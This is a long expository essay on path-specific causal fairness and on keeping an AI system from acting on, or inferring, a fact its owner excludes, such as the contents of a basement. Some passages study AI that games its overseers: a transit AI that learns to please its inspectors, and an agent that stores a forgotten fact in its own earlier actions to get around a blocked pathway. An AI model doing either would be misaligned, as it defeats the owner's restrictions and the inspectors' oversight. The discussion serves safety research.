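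Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the distinctive way that sex discrimination is, because society does not treat people differently according to their earlobes. A model that separates sex from its social "effects" reduces sex to a trait like attached earlobes. They conclude that there is little moral basis for separating direct from indirect effects, and instead propose diagrams of what makes up a social category. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the counterfactual model of discrimination used in law and social science is wrong.

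Defenders of causal fairness have several replies. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points to experiments that, like the CV studies, change only a signal of race. He considers these compatible with the view that race is socially constructed, and accepts that sociological and moral questions help determine what counts as a signal of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since examined the related practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, which researchers commonly equate with disparate treatment. They note that if the two are equivalent, studies of perceived race could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in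 court.

Signals of gender, such as an applicant's name, help us study the direct arrow from gender to the admissions decision. If changing the name on an application changes the decision, we learn how the university reacts to the name. But we can't use this test to learn whether department choice is an effect of gender or part of it, so it doesn't help with the pathway through department.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) answers the objection more directly by treating race as a high-level summary of lower-level features. The modeller has to state which features make up race, and this preserves modularity because it separates what constitutes race from what race causes. Others can then challenge the choice of features on empirical or moral grounds. This seems the best of the replies, but analysts must also agree on those features before they can consider the pathways.

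### What carries over to exclusions

The constitution objection has little force against the basement rule. A tin of solvent and an entry in the delivery records are separate things, like the rock and the window. The owner can have the solvent without the entry by paying cash in a shop, or the entry without the solvent by sending an order to a friend's house. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's own contrast with earlobes suggests that plain physical facts are suitable variables for a causal model.

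Many facts that people might want to exclude are hard to separate from their supposed effects. Suppose the owner forbids the assistant to act on his being in debt. The warning letters are effects of the debt, since he could be in debt without receiving any. But the unpaid balances are the debt itself, so it makes no sense to ask what the assistant would do if he were in debt with no unpaid balances. To check for this problem, the designer can ask whether the fact could remain if its supposed effect disappeared. If it couldn't, the designer should define the excluded fact more narrowly or treat the two as one variable. Exclusions concerning someone's religion, disability or occupation will often need this check, because each of those words covers many circumstances and practices.

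Whatever the fact to be hidden, the designer has to supply the list of forbidden pathways, because resolving variables, proxies, redlining attributes and the set π are all inputs to the mathematics. The owner of a house has the authority to settle such questions by stating his wishes, but for some exclusions nobody has that authority. In the transit system that Kumar and Garrabrant imagined, the AI should not learn to design whatever wins the inspectors' approval. Surveys of passengers would help it design a good system, but they would also help it please the inspectors, who have much the same tastes. The surveys present the same problem as department choice, and whether to allow them depends on how independent the inspection needs to be.

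The designer also needs a default for pathways that nobody has thought of. If the assistant starts to infer solvents from the electricity used by a ventilation fan, the sceptic's rule forbids it from acting on that inference and the benevolent rule permits it. The sceptic's default is safer when a leak would do serious harm, but it blocks harmless uses until somebody approves them.

Neither default covers variables that only share a cause with the excluded fact, such as the videos about the owner's hobby, furniture restoration. Kusner and colleagues address the equivalent problem in fairness by also protecting the causes of a protected attribute. If race is protected, so is the mother's race. The owner could likewise add his hobby to the exclusion, but the designer would then have to judge every pathway that leads out of the hobby, including the one through which the assistant learns when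 to heat the workshop.

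## How is a trained predictor made to disregard a forbidden pathway?

A predictor trained on past data learns whatever helps it predict, including influence that travels along forbidden pathways. To prevent this, a developer can constrain the training, remove the affected variables or correct them. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* compares these strategies on one linear model.

Imagine a firm that scores applicants for a physical job. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, C is age, M is years of work experience, L is the result of a strength test, and Y is the score. In the firm's past data:

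- M = C − 20 + A + ε_m
- L = M + 2A + ε_l
- Y = M + 2L + 3A + ε_y

Each ε is independent noise with mean zero. Men average one more year of experience because women more often take time out for children. The firm accepts that gender affects the score through strength (A → L → Y). It forbids the direct arrow A → Y and every pathway that begins with A → M.

The forbidden effect totals 6, with 3 direct, 1 through experience, and 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 through experience and then strength. The allowed effect is 2 × 2 = 4. Two 30-year-old men apply, each with 11.5 years of experience. One scores 12.5 on the strength test and the other 14.5, so an ordinary predictor gives them 39.5 and 43.5.

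### Constrain, remove or correct

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) choose the model parameters that make the past data most likely while keeping the estimated effect through the forbidden pathway between two bounds close to zero. The resulting model describes a "fair world" that is as close to the real one as this constraint allows.

If training meets the condition by dropping A from the equations for M and Y and changing nothing else, the firm still can't put an applicant's actual record into the new equations. The man with 12.5 in the test would get 11.5 + 25 = 36.5, and 3 of those points come from the extra year of experience he owes to his gender. Nabi and Shpitser explain that new applicants come from the unfair world, whereas the model describes the fair one. They therefore ignore his experience and test result and average over the values that a man of 30 would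 have in the fair world, which are 10 years and a test result of 12, for a score of 34. The other man also gets 34, although he did better in the test. Nabi and Shpitser consider this loss of information unavoidable, and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also identifies prediction for new cases as a key difficulty of the approach.

A simpler method is to remove every variable on a forbidden pathway. Here the firm leaves out A, M and L and predicts from age alone. If half of past applicants were men, everyone aged 30 gets a score of 35. This requires only a graph, not equations, but it discards the allowed effect along with the forbidden one. The method of Kilbertus and colleagues discards less. It keeps L and gives M a weight of −2, so the score becomes 2L − 2M and experience cancels out. The score still uses the test result, but it loses everything about experience, including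 the part unrelated to gender.

Chiappa and Gillam correct the variables instead. For the man with 12.5 in the test:

1. Infer his noise terms from his record. ε_m is 11.5 − 10 − 1 = 0.5, and ε_l is 12.5 − 11.5 − 2 = −1.
2. Recompute his experience with A at its baseline value, 0. This gives 10 + 0.5 = 10.5.
3. Recompute his test result from the corrected experience but with his actual gender, because the arrow A → L is allowed. This gives 10.5 + 2 − 1 = 11.5.
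4. Recompute his score without the direct contribution of gender. This gives 10.5 + 23 = 33.5.

We could also have subtracted 6 from 39.5. That shortcut works only because the forbidden effect in this model is the same for everyone.

| | Test result 12.5 | Test result 14.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Constrain and average | 34 | 34 |
| Remove | 35 | 35 |
| Correct | 33.5 | 37.5 |

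Only correction removes the forbidden 6 points and keeps the 4-point difference between the two men.

### When the equations are not linear

Real data rarely follow such simple equations, so Chiappa and Gillam also built a version with neural networks. Each variable that needs correcting gets a hidden variable, H, which serves as the noise term. One network learns to estimate which values of H fit a person's record. The program draws several hundred of these values, uses each to recompute the record with A at its baseline along the forbidden arrows, and averages the resulting predictions. If H differed between men and women, the recomputed record would still contain the forbidden influence. Training therefore penalises such differences, which arise when the model fits the data badly.

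Sometimes no predictor can satisfy the whole rule, even with the right equations. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) requires a predictor to ignore a forbidden direct cause and respond to an allowed cause exactly as strongly as the real outcome does. The paper proves that such a predictor exists only if the data meet a condition that amounts to the two causes not interacting. This condition fails for the assistant that took smoke more seriously when the records showed solvents, where Y = S + 2D + S × D. One more unit of smoke adds 1 + D to the score, so the assistant can't match the full effect of smoke while disregarding the records.

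### Who holds the excluded fact?

In the linear version of the house, the correction replaces D with D − 3K. This keeps the noise in D, including the neighbour's order, so the household with four recorded orders is now counted as having one and gets the score of 4.5 that the specification requires.

But nobody can subtract 3K without knowing K, so to make the assistant disregard what is in the basement, somebody has to tell some part of the system what is there. The strategies require different amounts of information. Removal needs only the knowledge that K affects D. Constrained training needs K for every household in the training data, and some versions also need it for new cases. Correction needs K for the training households and for every household the assistant later serves.

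The owner could give K to a separate filter that sits between the delivery records and the assistant. The assistant must never see the original records, because the difference between four orders and one would reveal K. This arrangement suits an owner who only wants to avoid embarrassment in front of guests. It does not prevent mind crime, because the same computation would still happen in another component.

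Organisations that share a model face the same problem with protected attributes. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, consider a bank, an employer and a credit bureau that hold different facts about the same people and train one lending model without pooling their data. One trusted party holds the protected attribute, or a sealed hardware enclave processes it. The others receive only a summary with added noise, which they use to identify the variables of their own that respond to the attribute. The formal privacy guarantee covers this summary but not the rest of the training.

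If nobody has recorded K, the filter has to infer it from the smoke and the deliveries, so the designer must build the inference that the owner wanted to avoid. The filter will also get K wrong when a house has no solvents but its neighbour has ordered three tins, because that house looks much like one with solvents. It would then subtract three orders and delete the information that it was supposed to keep. A survey of volunteers' basements could show the designer that solvents add three orders on average, but not which other households have solvents. The designer can instead remove D altogether or ask the owner.

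### What the early experiments found

The first tests used small, familiar datasets. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the courts had assessed with a risk tool called COMPAS. In their assumed graph, race affects reoffending directly and through prior convictions, and they treated the use of prior convictions as fair. Nabi and Shpitser also used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, as did Chiappa and Gillam. In the graph for Adult, sex affects income through marital status, education and work, with additional arrows that skip some of these steps.

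Chiappa and Gillam added two tests. One used records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, which they altered so that sex affected admission directly. The other used records of 1,000 loan applicants from the German Credit dataset.

| Data | Forbidden pathways | Strategy | Accuracy before and after | Remaining forbidden effect (odds ratio, 1 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race, directly | Constrain | 67.8%, 66.4% | 0.95 to 1.05 (was 1.3) |
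| Adult | Sex, directly and through marital status | Constrain | 82%, 72% | 0.95 to 1.05 (was 3.16) |
| Adult | The same | Correct | 82.7%, 79.4% | Not reported |
| Altered Berkeley | Sex, directly | Correct | 71.6%, 67.1% | Not reported |
| German Credit | Sex, directly and through savings and housing | Correct | 76.0%, 76.0% | Not reported |

Some loss of accuracy is intended, because the altered Berkeley data contain discrimination and a predictor that ignores it will predict those decisions less well. Using department choice alone gives 67.9% accuracy, so the correction itself lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

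The Adult results are harder to excuse. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted a low income would be more accurate than the constrained model, which reached 72%. Correction reached 79.4% after 15,000 training steps, but its accuracy had dropped to 74.0% after 20,000, which Chiappa and Gillam compare to a dummy classifier. They also measured how much the hidden variables still differed between men and women, but not the remaining effect on predictions. Correction removes that effect by construction, but only if the fitted model is right.

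Deleting the protected attribute reduced accuracy on COMPAS to 64.0%, a larger drop than under the constraint. On Adult, deletion did not reduce accuracy, but it left the pathway through marital status open.

### Fair on average or fair to each person?

Nabi and Shpitser constrain only an average, which can hide large effects on individuals. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, tried to limit the share of people for whom the forbidden pathways change the decision at all. Nobody can measure this share directly, because each person's record shows only one value of the attribute. But it can't exceed a bound that depends on two averages:

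share affected ≤ 2 × [p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁)]

Here p₀ is the share of people who would get a favourable decision with the attribute at its baseline, and p₁ the share who would get one with the attribute changed along the forbidden pathways. If both are one half, the average effect is zero but the bound is 1, so every decision might depend on the attribute. Chikahara and colleagues penalise the bound during training.

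The guarantee is very restrictive, because the bound reaches zero only if p₀ and p₁ are both 0 or both 1, so everybody gets the same decision. With a milder penalty and the same graphs as Chiappa and Gillam, accuracy was 75.0% on German Credit, compared with 81.0% for an unconstrained classifier, and 75.2% on Adult, compared with 83.2%. The Adult result is again about what a program would get by predicting a low income for everyone, although Chikahara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight.

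Limiting only the average effect gave 81.2% accuracy on Adult, compared with 73.4% for correction and 74.7% for removal. This was well above the 72% Nabi and Shpitser reported, probably because this classifier used the whole record instead of averaging over parts of it. Limiting the average effect brought the mean close to zero, but the bound remained large, so some individual decisions may still have depended on sex. In a synthetic dataset where noise multiplied other variables instead of adding to them, correction left effects that varied widely from person to person.

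### Newer methods and a hospital study

Later work has extended all three strategies. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) also uses constraints and allows any set of pathways to be forbidden. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that combine the prediction from a person's actual record with the prediction from the record they would have had with another value of the attribute. The first man above scores 39.5, and as a woman he would have scored 29.5. The average is 34.5 whichever record is the real one, so nobody has to choose a baseline. However, averaging blocks every pathway, including the allowed one.

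*FairPFN* (2025) uses a model pretrained to work on many different tables of data. On two real datasets, the protected attribute's average effect on its predictions was below 0.01, and accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. But as the effect of race fell, the predictions became more correlated with sex. A designer who excludes one fact should therefore check whether the system now relies more on another.

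Wasif and colleagues' system penalises the shared model when its prediction changes after an edit to a person's permitted mediators. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, such edits reversed 0.09% of the system's decisions, compared with 0.68% for the best alternative. Its accuracy was 72.2%, about a percentage point lower than that alternative's. When the data were distributed unevenly, the edits reversed 0.12% of the system's decisions and at least 6.2% of each alternative's. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because a trained generator produced the edits, nobody knows the true counterfactuals, and the alternatives used different generators. The experiments also used a statistical score to label fixed percentages of the variables as mediators and proxies, whereas in a real deployment somebody would have to decide which variables to permit.

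Path-specific methods have also reached hospitals, so far to measure an effect. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to give readings that are too high for patients with dark skin. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked how this influences the use of ventilators. They studied 37,222 admissions in eICU, a database of American intensive-care units, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, which covers one Boston hospital. Their measure is the average of

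Y(1) − Y(1, V(0, W(1))),

where 1 stands for Black and 0 for White, V is the set of oxygen readings, and W is the other measurements taken after admission. It compares Black patients' treatment with the treatment they would have had if race had not affected the oxygen readings directly.

Through this pathway, Black patients were slightly less likely to be put on a ventilator, by 0.21 percentage points in eICU and 0.46 in MIMIC-IV, and they stayed on it longer, by 2.3 and 7.4 hours respectively. An analysis that ignored the other measurements could reverse the direction of the disparity. Because V includes both the true oxygen level and the oximeter's error, these differences can't be attributed entirely to the device. A hospital that wanted to block the pathway would first have to separate the error from the true oxygen level.

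### Would anyone choose the resulting decisions?

These methods take the causal rule as given. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that the decisions such rules produce are usually worse than they need to be, by the standards of a wide range of people.

Nilforoshan and colleagues use the example of a college with a limited number of places. Each stakeholder values an applicant by the chance that the applicant will graduate, plus a bonus for members of an underrepresented group. Stakeholders may disagree about the size of the bonus, which can be zero. The paper proves that for almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies path-specific fairness, the college could adopt another policy that every stakeholder prefers. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the better policy produces both more graduates and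 a more diverse class. The theorem also covers counterfactual fairness and two criteria that compare error rates.

The theorem holds for any set of stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and who rank applicants within each group in the same order. It also assumes that applicants' values vary smoothly instead of bunching at a few points, and that the fairness rule sorts people into finitely many categories. "Almost every" allows exceptions, but a randomly drawn distribution would almost never be one.

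A second theorem shows that the fairness rule can force the college to admit people by lottery. It assumes that the rule must hold among people with identical records, that there are finitely many possible records, and that a change of race along the forbidden pathways could turn any record into any record of the other group. Under the rule, the chance of admission for the record with the highest chance must equal the average chance across the records that such applicants might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it equals the maximum, so everyone in the other group has the same chance. Applying the rule again to any remaining record gives the same chance. In the simulation this happened even though the rule blocked only one pathway, from race through educational opportunity to test scores, and allowed race to affect decisions directly. If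 the college also recorded age, and race did not affect it, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The lottery argument fails if changing the attribute shifts everybody's score by the same amount. This happens in the basement, where solvents add exactly three orders to every household's records. The assistant can follow the rule without choosing at random by offering thinner above four orders in houses with solvents and above one in houses without. The dominance theorem doesn't apply here either, because it assumes there is no such fixed relation between actual and counterfactual values. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect exact shifts to be rare among people, whose test scores probably depend on race in complicated ways. They propose instead that the college include diversity in its goals and choose the policy with the best expected results, though this still requires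 estimating those results and agreeing on the goals.

In 2018, before the theorem appeared, Loftus and colleagues defended causal fairness by arguing that it is unfair for people to get different outcomes because of factors outside their control. They cited studies in which most participants wanted redistribution to depend on how much control people had over their situation. Someone who holds this view cares about why an applicant was rejected, but the stakeholders in the theorem care only about who gets in. The theorem therefore shows what is lost by following the principle, but it doesn't show that the principle is mistaken.

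*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which pathways are admissible. This gives defenders only limited help, because the theorem also covers path-specific rules. Requiring fairness across broader groups instead of for each complete record avoids the lottery, but every stakeholder in the class would typically still prefer some other policy.

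The owner of the basement isn't in the class of stakeholders either. He knows that an assistant might be more helpful if it used everything in the delivery records, but he has asked for one that doesn't. The result matters more when people want an exclusion only for its consequences. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted the transit AI to have no model of its inspectors so that the city would get a better transit system, and a rule that made the system worse by everybody's standards would defeat that purpose.

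## Does blocking a pathway leave the system ignorant?

Blocking a pathway limits how K can influence the output, but the assistant can still infer K from its remaining evidence. In the linear version of the house, the smoke reading is S = 2K + T. Suppose half of all houses store solvents and the noise T follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Readings then cluster around 0 in houses without solvents and around 2 in houses with them. Guessing "solvents" whenever S is above 1, and "no solvents" otherwise, is right about 97.7% of the time, because the guess is wrong only when the noise pushes a reading more than two standard deviations towards the other cluster.

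This can happen even when the delivery pathway is fully blocked. If the assistant could also read the original delivery records, and their noise had the same spread, its best guess would be right 99.98% of the time. Blocking the pathway lowers its accuracy by about two percentage points. Even a guest who hears only the corrected output, S + 2D(0), could guess the contents of the basement correctly about 81% of the time.

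This would matter less if somebody had written the assistant's equation by hand, because the equation would fix how the assistant uses the smoke reading. A trained assistant learns its equation in training. It might infer from the smoke reading that the house has solvents and then offer paint thinner in front of guests. The influence would travel along K → S → Y, which the owner allowed, but the assistant would be doing what he wanted to prevent.

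### Four routes to the excluded fact

Under a rule about causal pathways, a system can still infer K from an allowed mediator, such as smoke. Language models can likewise piece together facts that developers removed from their training text.

Another route runs through common causes. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) call the resulting difference in outcomes a spurious effect, and Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, define it for an attribute like K as

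P(Y(0) = y | K = 1) − P(Y(0) = y | K = 0).

Both terms describe the output with the basement emptied, one for households that really store solvents and the other for households that don't. Suppose half of all owners restore furniture, 80% of restorers store solvents, and 20% of other owners do. All the restorers watch furniture videos and nobody else does. An assistant that offers thinner to anyone who watches the videos will offer it in 80% of houses with solvents and 20% of houses without. Emptying every basement would change neither figure. The effect of K along every causal pathway is therefore zero, and the spurious effect is 60 percentage points.

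Spurious effects occur in real systems. Rho and colleagues found a positive spurious effect of being African-American on COMPAS risk scores. Their causal diagram includes birthplace as a possible common cause of race and the score.

Selection can reveal K even without a common cause. Suppose an insurer pays for assistants only in houses with solvents, old wiring or both. An assistant that finds new wiring can be certain that the house has solvents, although the wiring has no causal connection with them.

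The last route concerns facts that have no causes, such as whether 333 is prime. Causal models can't express a ban on knowing such facts. The probabilistic definition of ignorance also fails, because a quantity that never varies is statistically independent of everything. A program with "333 is not prime" stored in its memory would therefore count as ignorant of that fact. A designer could instead treat the result of a particular calculation as a variable and stop it from affecting the output, but would then need to list every calculation that reveals the answer.

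### What does the system have a reason to find out?

A system that could infer a fact won't necessarily do so. Researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators have tried to predict when it will, using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. They assume the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning a decision rule that gives the highest expected utility possible with the information available.

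In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say that an agent has an observation incentive for a variable X if the best payoff it can expect is strictly higher when it sees X than when it doesn't. The graph permits such an incentive exactly when X is d-connected to a payoff downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent sees. If X is hidden, the incentive may lead the agent to infer X from what it does see. If the model is incomplete, the agent may even find a way to observe X directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

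Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, thought this definition overstated what drives behaviour. A pilot whose altimeter is broken beyond repair would still have an observation incentive for altitude, though altitude can't affect what the pilot does. They proposed the response incentive. A variable X has one if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances. The graph permits this exactly when three conditions hold:

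- A directed path leads from X to something the agent observes, W.
- A directed path leads from the decision to the payoff.
- W is d-connected to the payoff, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

They apply both ideas to a program that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. In this invented example, age affects accident rates, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded. Marital status affects none of these. The program is rewarded for predicting recorded accidents.

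| | Would seeing it improve the predictions? (observation incentive) | Must the best predictions respond to it? (response incentive) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | No |
| Race | No | Yes |
| Marital status | No | No |

Age would be useful, but none of the program's inputs depend on it. Race influences address, which the best predictions use, but adds nothing once the address is known. Marital status is one of the inputs, but using it would not improve the predictions.

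A response incentive is a reason for a variable to influence the system's decision, and an observation incentive is a reason for the system to infer that variable. Neither incentive measures what the system knows. The program has no observation incentive for race, but if neighbourhoods are segregated, anyone could infer race from the addresses it holds.

Carey and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy that is counterfactually fair to an attribute exists if and only if the attribute has no response incentive. If some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, then changing a person's attribute never changes their decision, so the policy is counterfactually fair. If every optimal policy responds, each of them treats somebody differently because of the attribute. A developer can sometimes use the graph to rule out a response incentive before training, but can't use it to confirm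 one. Even without a response incentive, the theorem guarantees only that a fair optimal policy exists. Training may find a different policy, or stop well short of the optimum.

Adding the payoff to the graph also helps with the Berkeley case. Everitt and colleagues compare two universities that admit students partly by department. One wants to fill the right number of places in each department, while the other wants fewer women and uses department as a stand-in for gender. The causal pathway from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second may have an observation incentive for gender. The test is more practical for AI systems than for admissions offices, because a developer knows what objective a program is training on, while an outsider might not know a university's real objective.

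### Cutting off a proxy can create a reason to infer

In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school people attend, and school affects the education they get. The best predictions therefore respond to race, though adding race as an input would not improve them. If the university removes the school from the program's inputs, the response incentive disappears. But race would then improve the predictions, because it is informative about education. This gives the program an incentive to infer race, which it may be able to do from an unforeseen correlation in the remaining data.

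The same thing happens in the house. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to reproduce an old score, S + 2D, and takes away the delivery records to block the forbidden pathway. The assistant sees only smoke. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction of the old score is

S + 6 × P(K = 1 | S),

because solvents add three orders to the records on average and each order was worth two points. At a reading of 2, the assistant is almost certain that the house has solvents, so it gives a score of about 8. Averaged over the noise, solvents now raise the score by 7.6 points, against 8 under the old system and 2 under the owner's rule. Of the 6 forbidden points, 5.6 have come back along the allowed pathway. An auditor who checks K → D → Y will find nothing, since the assistant has no access to D.

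Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, found this problem in fairness. In their example, human reviewers score job applicants. They give 5 points for a degree in either maths or statistics, then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Four fifths of the mathematicians are men and four fifths of the statisticians are women. A program trained to predict these scores from the degree alone gives mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4. Gender has no effect through degree on the reviewers' scores, but it has an effect of 0.72 points through degree on the program's.

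Someone who had labelled the degree pathway fair would approve this program, and so would someone who looked only at the overall gap between men and women, which has shrunk from 2 points to 0.72. Ashurst and colleagues warn that any method that constrains training to reduce the effect along an unfair pathway risks moving that effect to a fair one. They suggest comparing the effect along each allowed pathway in the predictions with the effect along the matching pathway in the data. They call the increase a path-specific introduced effect and use it to tell whether a variable has become a proxy. In the house example, the smoke pathway's contribution rose from 2 points in the old score to 7.6 in the new one.

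Giving the system the excluded fact can remove the benefit of inferring it. Suppose equal numbers of men and women take a music course and do equally well in the final exam. The predictor's only input is the result of an entrance test that fails 10% of talented women and no talented men. If the predictor minimizes squared error, its forecasts for women average about 4 percentage points below its forecasts for men. When each student's sex is added as an input, the predictor can correct for the biased test and the gap disappears. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works in general for loss functions that reward predicting the average outcome, but their result covers only the gap between groups. In this example, talented women who passed the entrance test get a slightly lower forecast than before, 0.903 instead of 0.905.

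In the basement example, a developer could train on S and K together. The best prediction is then S + 6K. Setting K to 0 leaves S and returns the smoke pathway to its proper strength of 2. As with the corrections in hiring, some part of the system has to learn the fact so that the output does not depend on it.

### Is there a path-specific response incentive?

Carey and colleagues left a path-specific version of the response incentive to future work, and *Agent Incentives* deferred it again. Ashurst and colleagues have since supplied most of one. They prove that a graph permits every optimal predictor to have a positive introduced effect along a chosen set of pathways exactly when one of those pathways reaches the predictor through a feature that is useful given the others. If the chosen pathways lead only to the prediction, the effect on the label along them is zero, so the theorem gives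 the condition under which every optimal predictor might have to carry an effect along those pathways. For the assistant with both inputs, K → D → Y meets this condition because the records help to predict the old score.

This version covers only average effects in prediction problems, and the average effect can be zero even when the effects on individual houses are large. There still seems to be no criterion for individual responses that applies to all kinds of decision problems.

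The condition is also easy to meet, and it identifies what is possible without measuring its size. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures size with the path-specific excess loss, which is how much a predictor's loss rises when it has to satisfy a causal fairness constraint. In the house, an assistant that follows the owner's rule misses the old score by 6 points whenever there are solvents, which gives an average squared error of 18. An assistant that breaks the rule can have an error of zero, so training on the old score will push hard towards breaking it.

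A system that acts more than once can also get around a blocked pathway by storing information in its earlier actions. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes an agent that sees how a coin landed, makes one decision, forgets the result and then has to name it. If the second decision can depend on the first, the agent can record the result in its first decision and always be right. Otherwise it is right half the time. An assistant that has to forget the delivery records each night could similarly leave the hall light on to remind itself about the solvents. For agents that forget in this way, researchers don't yet know whether any test of the graph can identify every case where the graph makes such a scheme impossible.

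### Restricting use instead of knowledge

Privacy researchers have definitions that target the use of information directly. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use in terms of a program's intermediate calculations. Proxy use occurs when the result of such a calculation is strongly associated with the protected information and causally influences the program's output. A program may therefore compute a near-perfect proxy, as long as the proxy doesn't affect the output.

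Datta and colleagues' definition covers cases that the pathway rule misses. If the assistant checks whether S is above 1 and offers thinner when it is, the check is a 97.7% accurate proxy for solvents and it changes the output. The furniture videos count too, since the association can come from a common cause. But the definition also flags the fire alarm, because it depends on smoke. A human judge therefore decides which flagged uses are inappropriate, and Datta and colleagues' repair algorithm removes those.

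That seems closer to what the owner meant than a list of arrows. He objects to an offer of thinner based on an inference about solvents, whichever sensor it came from, and not to smoke as such. But somebody has to break the program into meaningful steps, which is much harder for a large neural network than for a short decision tree. An inference spread over many steps might also fall below the threshold in each.

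Differential privacy limits influence more strictly but also allows inference. It requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number the designer chooses. *SoK: Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2020) shows that this requirement limits the causal effect of one data point on the output, whether or not different people's data are related. Many people take it to mean that nobody can learn much about that person, but that guarantee requires further assumptions about how different people's data are related.

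Suppose a landlord has put solvents in all 100 basements on an estate or in none of them. A program publishes the number of basements with solvents, plus the standard random noise for ε = 0.1. Changing one household's record changes the probability of any published number by at most about 10.5%. But the published number will usually be near 0 or 100, and a neighbour who guesses "solvents" when it is above 50 will be right about every house on the estate 99.7% of the time. The guess would be about as accurate for a household that withdrew its record.

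One practical advantage of differential privacy over a pathway rule is that it doesn't require a causal model of basements, fires and deliveries, because the intervention changes a record the designer already holds. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a smoke alarm from an offer of thinner.

### Do capable agents have to know?

All these rules allow the system to have knowledge, which may be fortunate. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more accurate the model. The theorem covers decisions that don't alter the other causes of the payoff, such as a program's forecasts.

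The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose false alarms are a nuisance and missed fires are a disaster. An experimenter tells the assistant that somebody has removed the solvents from some share of houses, and gradually raises that share. At some point a good assistant stops sounding the alarm at a faint trace of smoke. The share at which it stops depends on how likely solvents are to catch fire, so the experimenter can calculate that probability from it. Enough such experiments reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the payoff.

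In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as making an action produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The agent's choice shows which outcome it considers more likely. The world model recovered from these choices becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and handles longer goals. The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because their choices may not contain enough information to recover a model.

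In both cases the theorem shows that someone could work out the model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form. The results therefore count against a ban on inference but don't settle the question of a ban on representation, so someone worried about mind crime learns little from them about whether an AI must contain a detailed simulation of anybody.

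The theorems also concern how the world works, not the particular facts of one house. The 2024 theorem implies that a robust fire-watching assistant knows how often houses contain solvents and how solvents burn. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, so it does not cover hidden facts. Neither implies that the assistant knows what is in this basement. But an assistant that knows how solvents affect smoke and then reads the sensor is in the same position as the guesser who was right 97.7% of the time. A ban on knowing a particular fact is therefore realistic only if the permitted evidence reveals little about that fact.

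A ban on a whole subject is harder to maintain when the subject affects the payoff. A transit system's success depends on its passengers' choices, so an AI that designs good systems for many different cities will need some model of how people travel. The theorem gives reason to expect the AI to model its inspectors' tastes if its payoff is their approval, but not if its payoff is measured travel time, which those tastes don't affect. Distant aliens don't affect travel times either, so excluding knowledge of them should still have little effect on the AI's performance.

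A designer who still wants the system to be ignorant of a relevant subject can get that by accepting worse performance or giving the system a narrower job. A behaviorist genie, which is not allowed to model minds in detail, doesn't need to understand drivers if it only designs bridges for traffic loads that its operators specify. It will need to understand them if the operators also expect its bridges to cope when a new toll changes how people drive.

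## When can the effect along a pathway be computed from data?

So far we have known the equations of the house because we wrote them. A designer usually has only a causal graph and some data, and these may not determine how much of K's influence travels along a forbidden pathway. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the data determine it, meaning that every causal model with that graph and that data gives the effect the same value. Avin and colleagues note that to show an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models with the same graph and data that give the effect different values.

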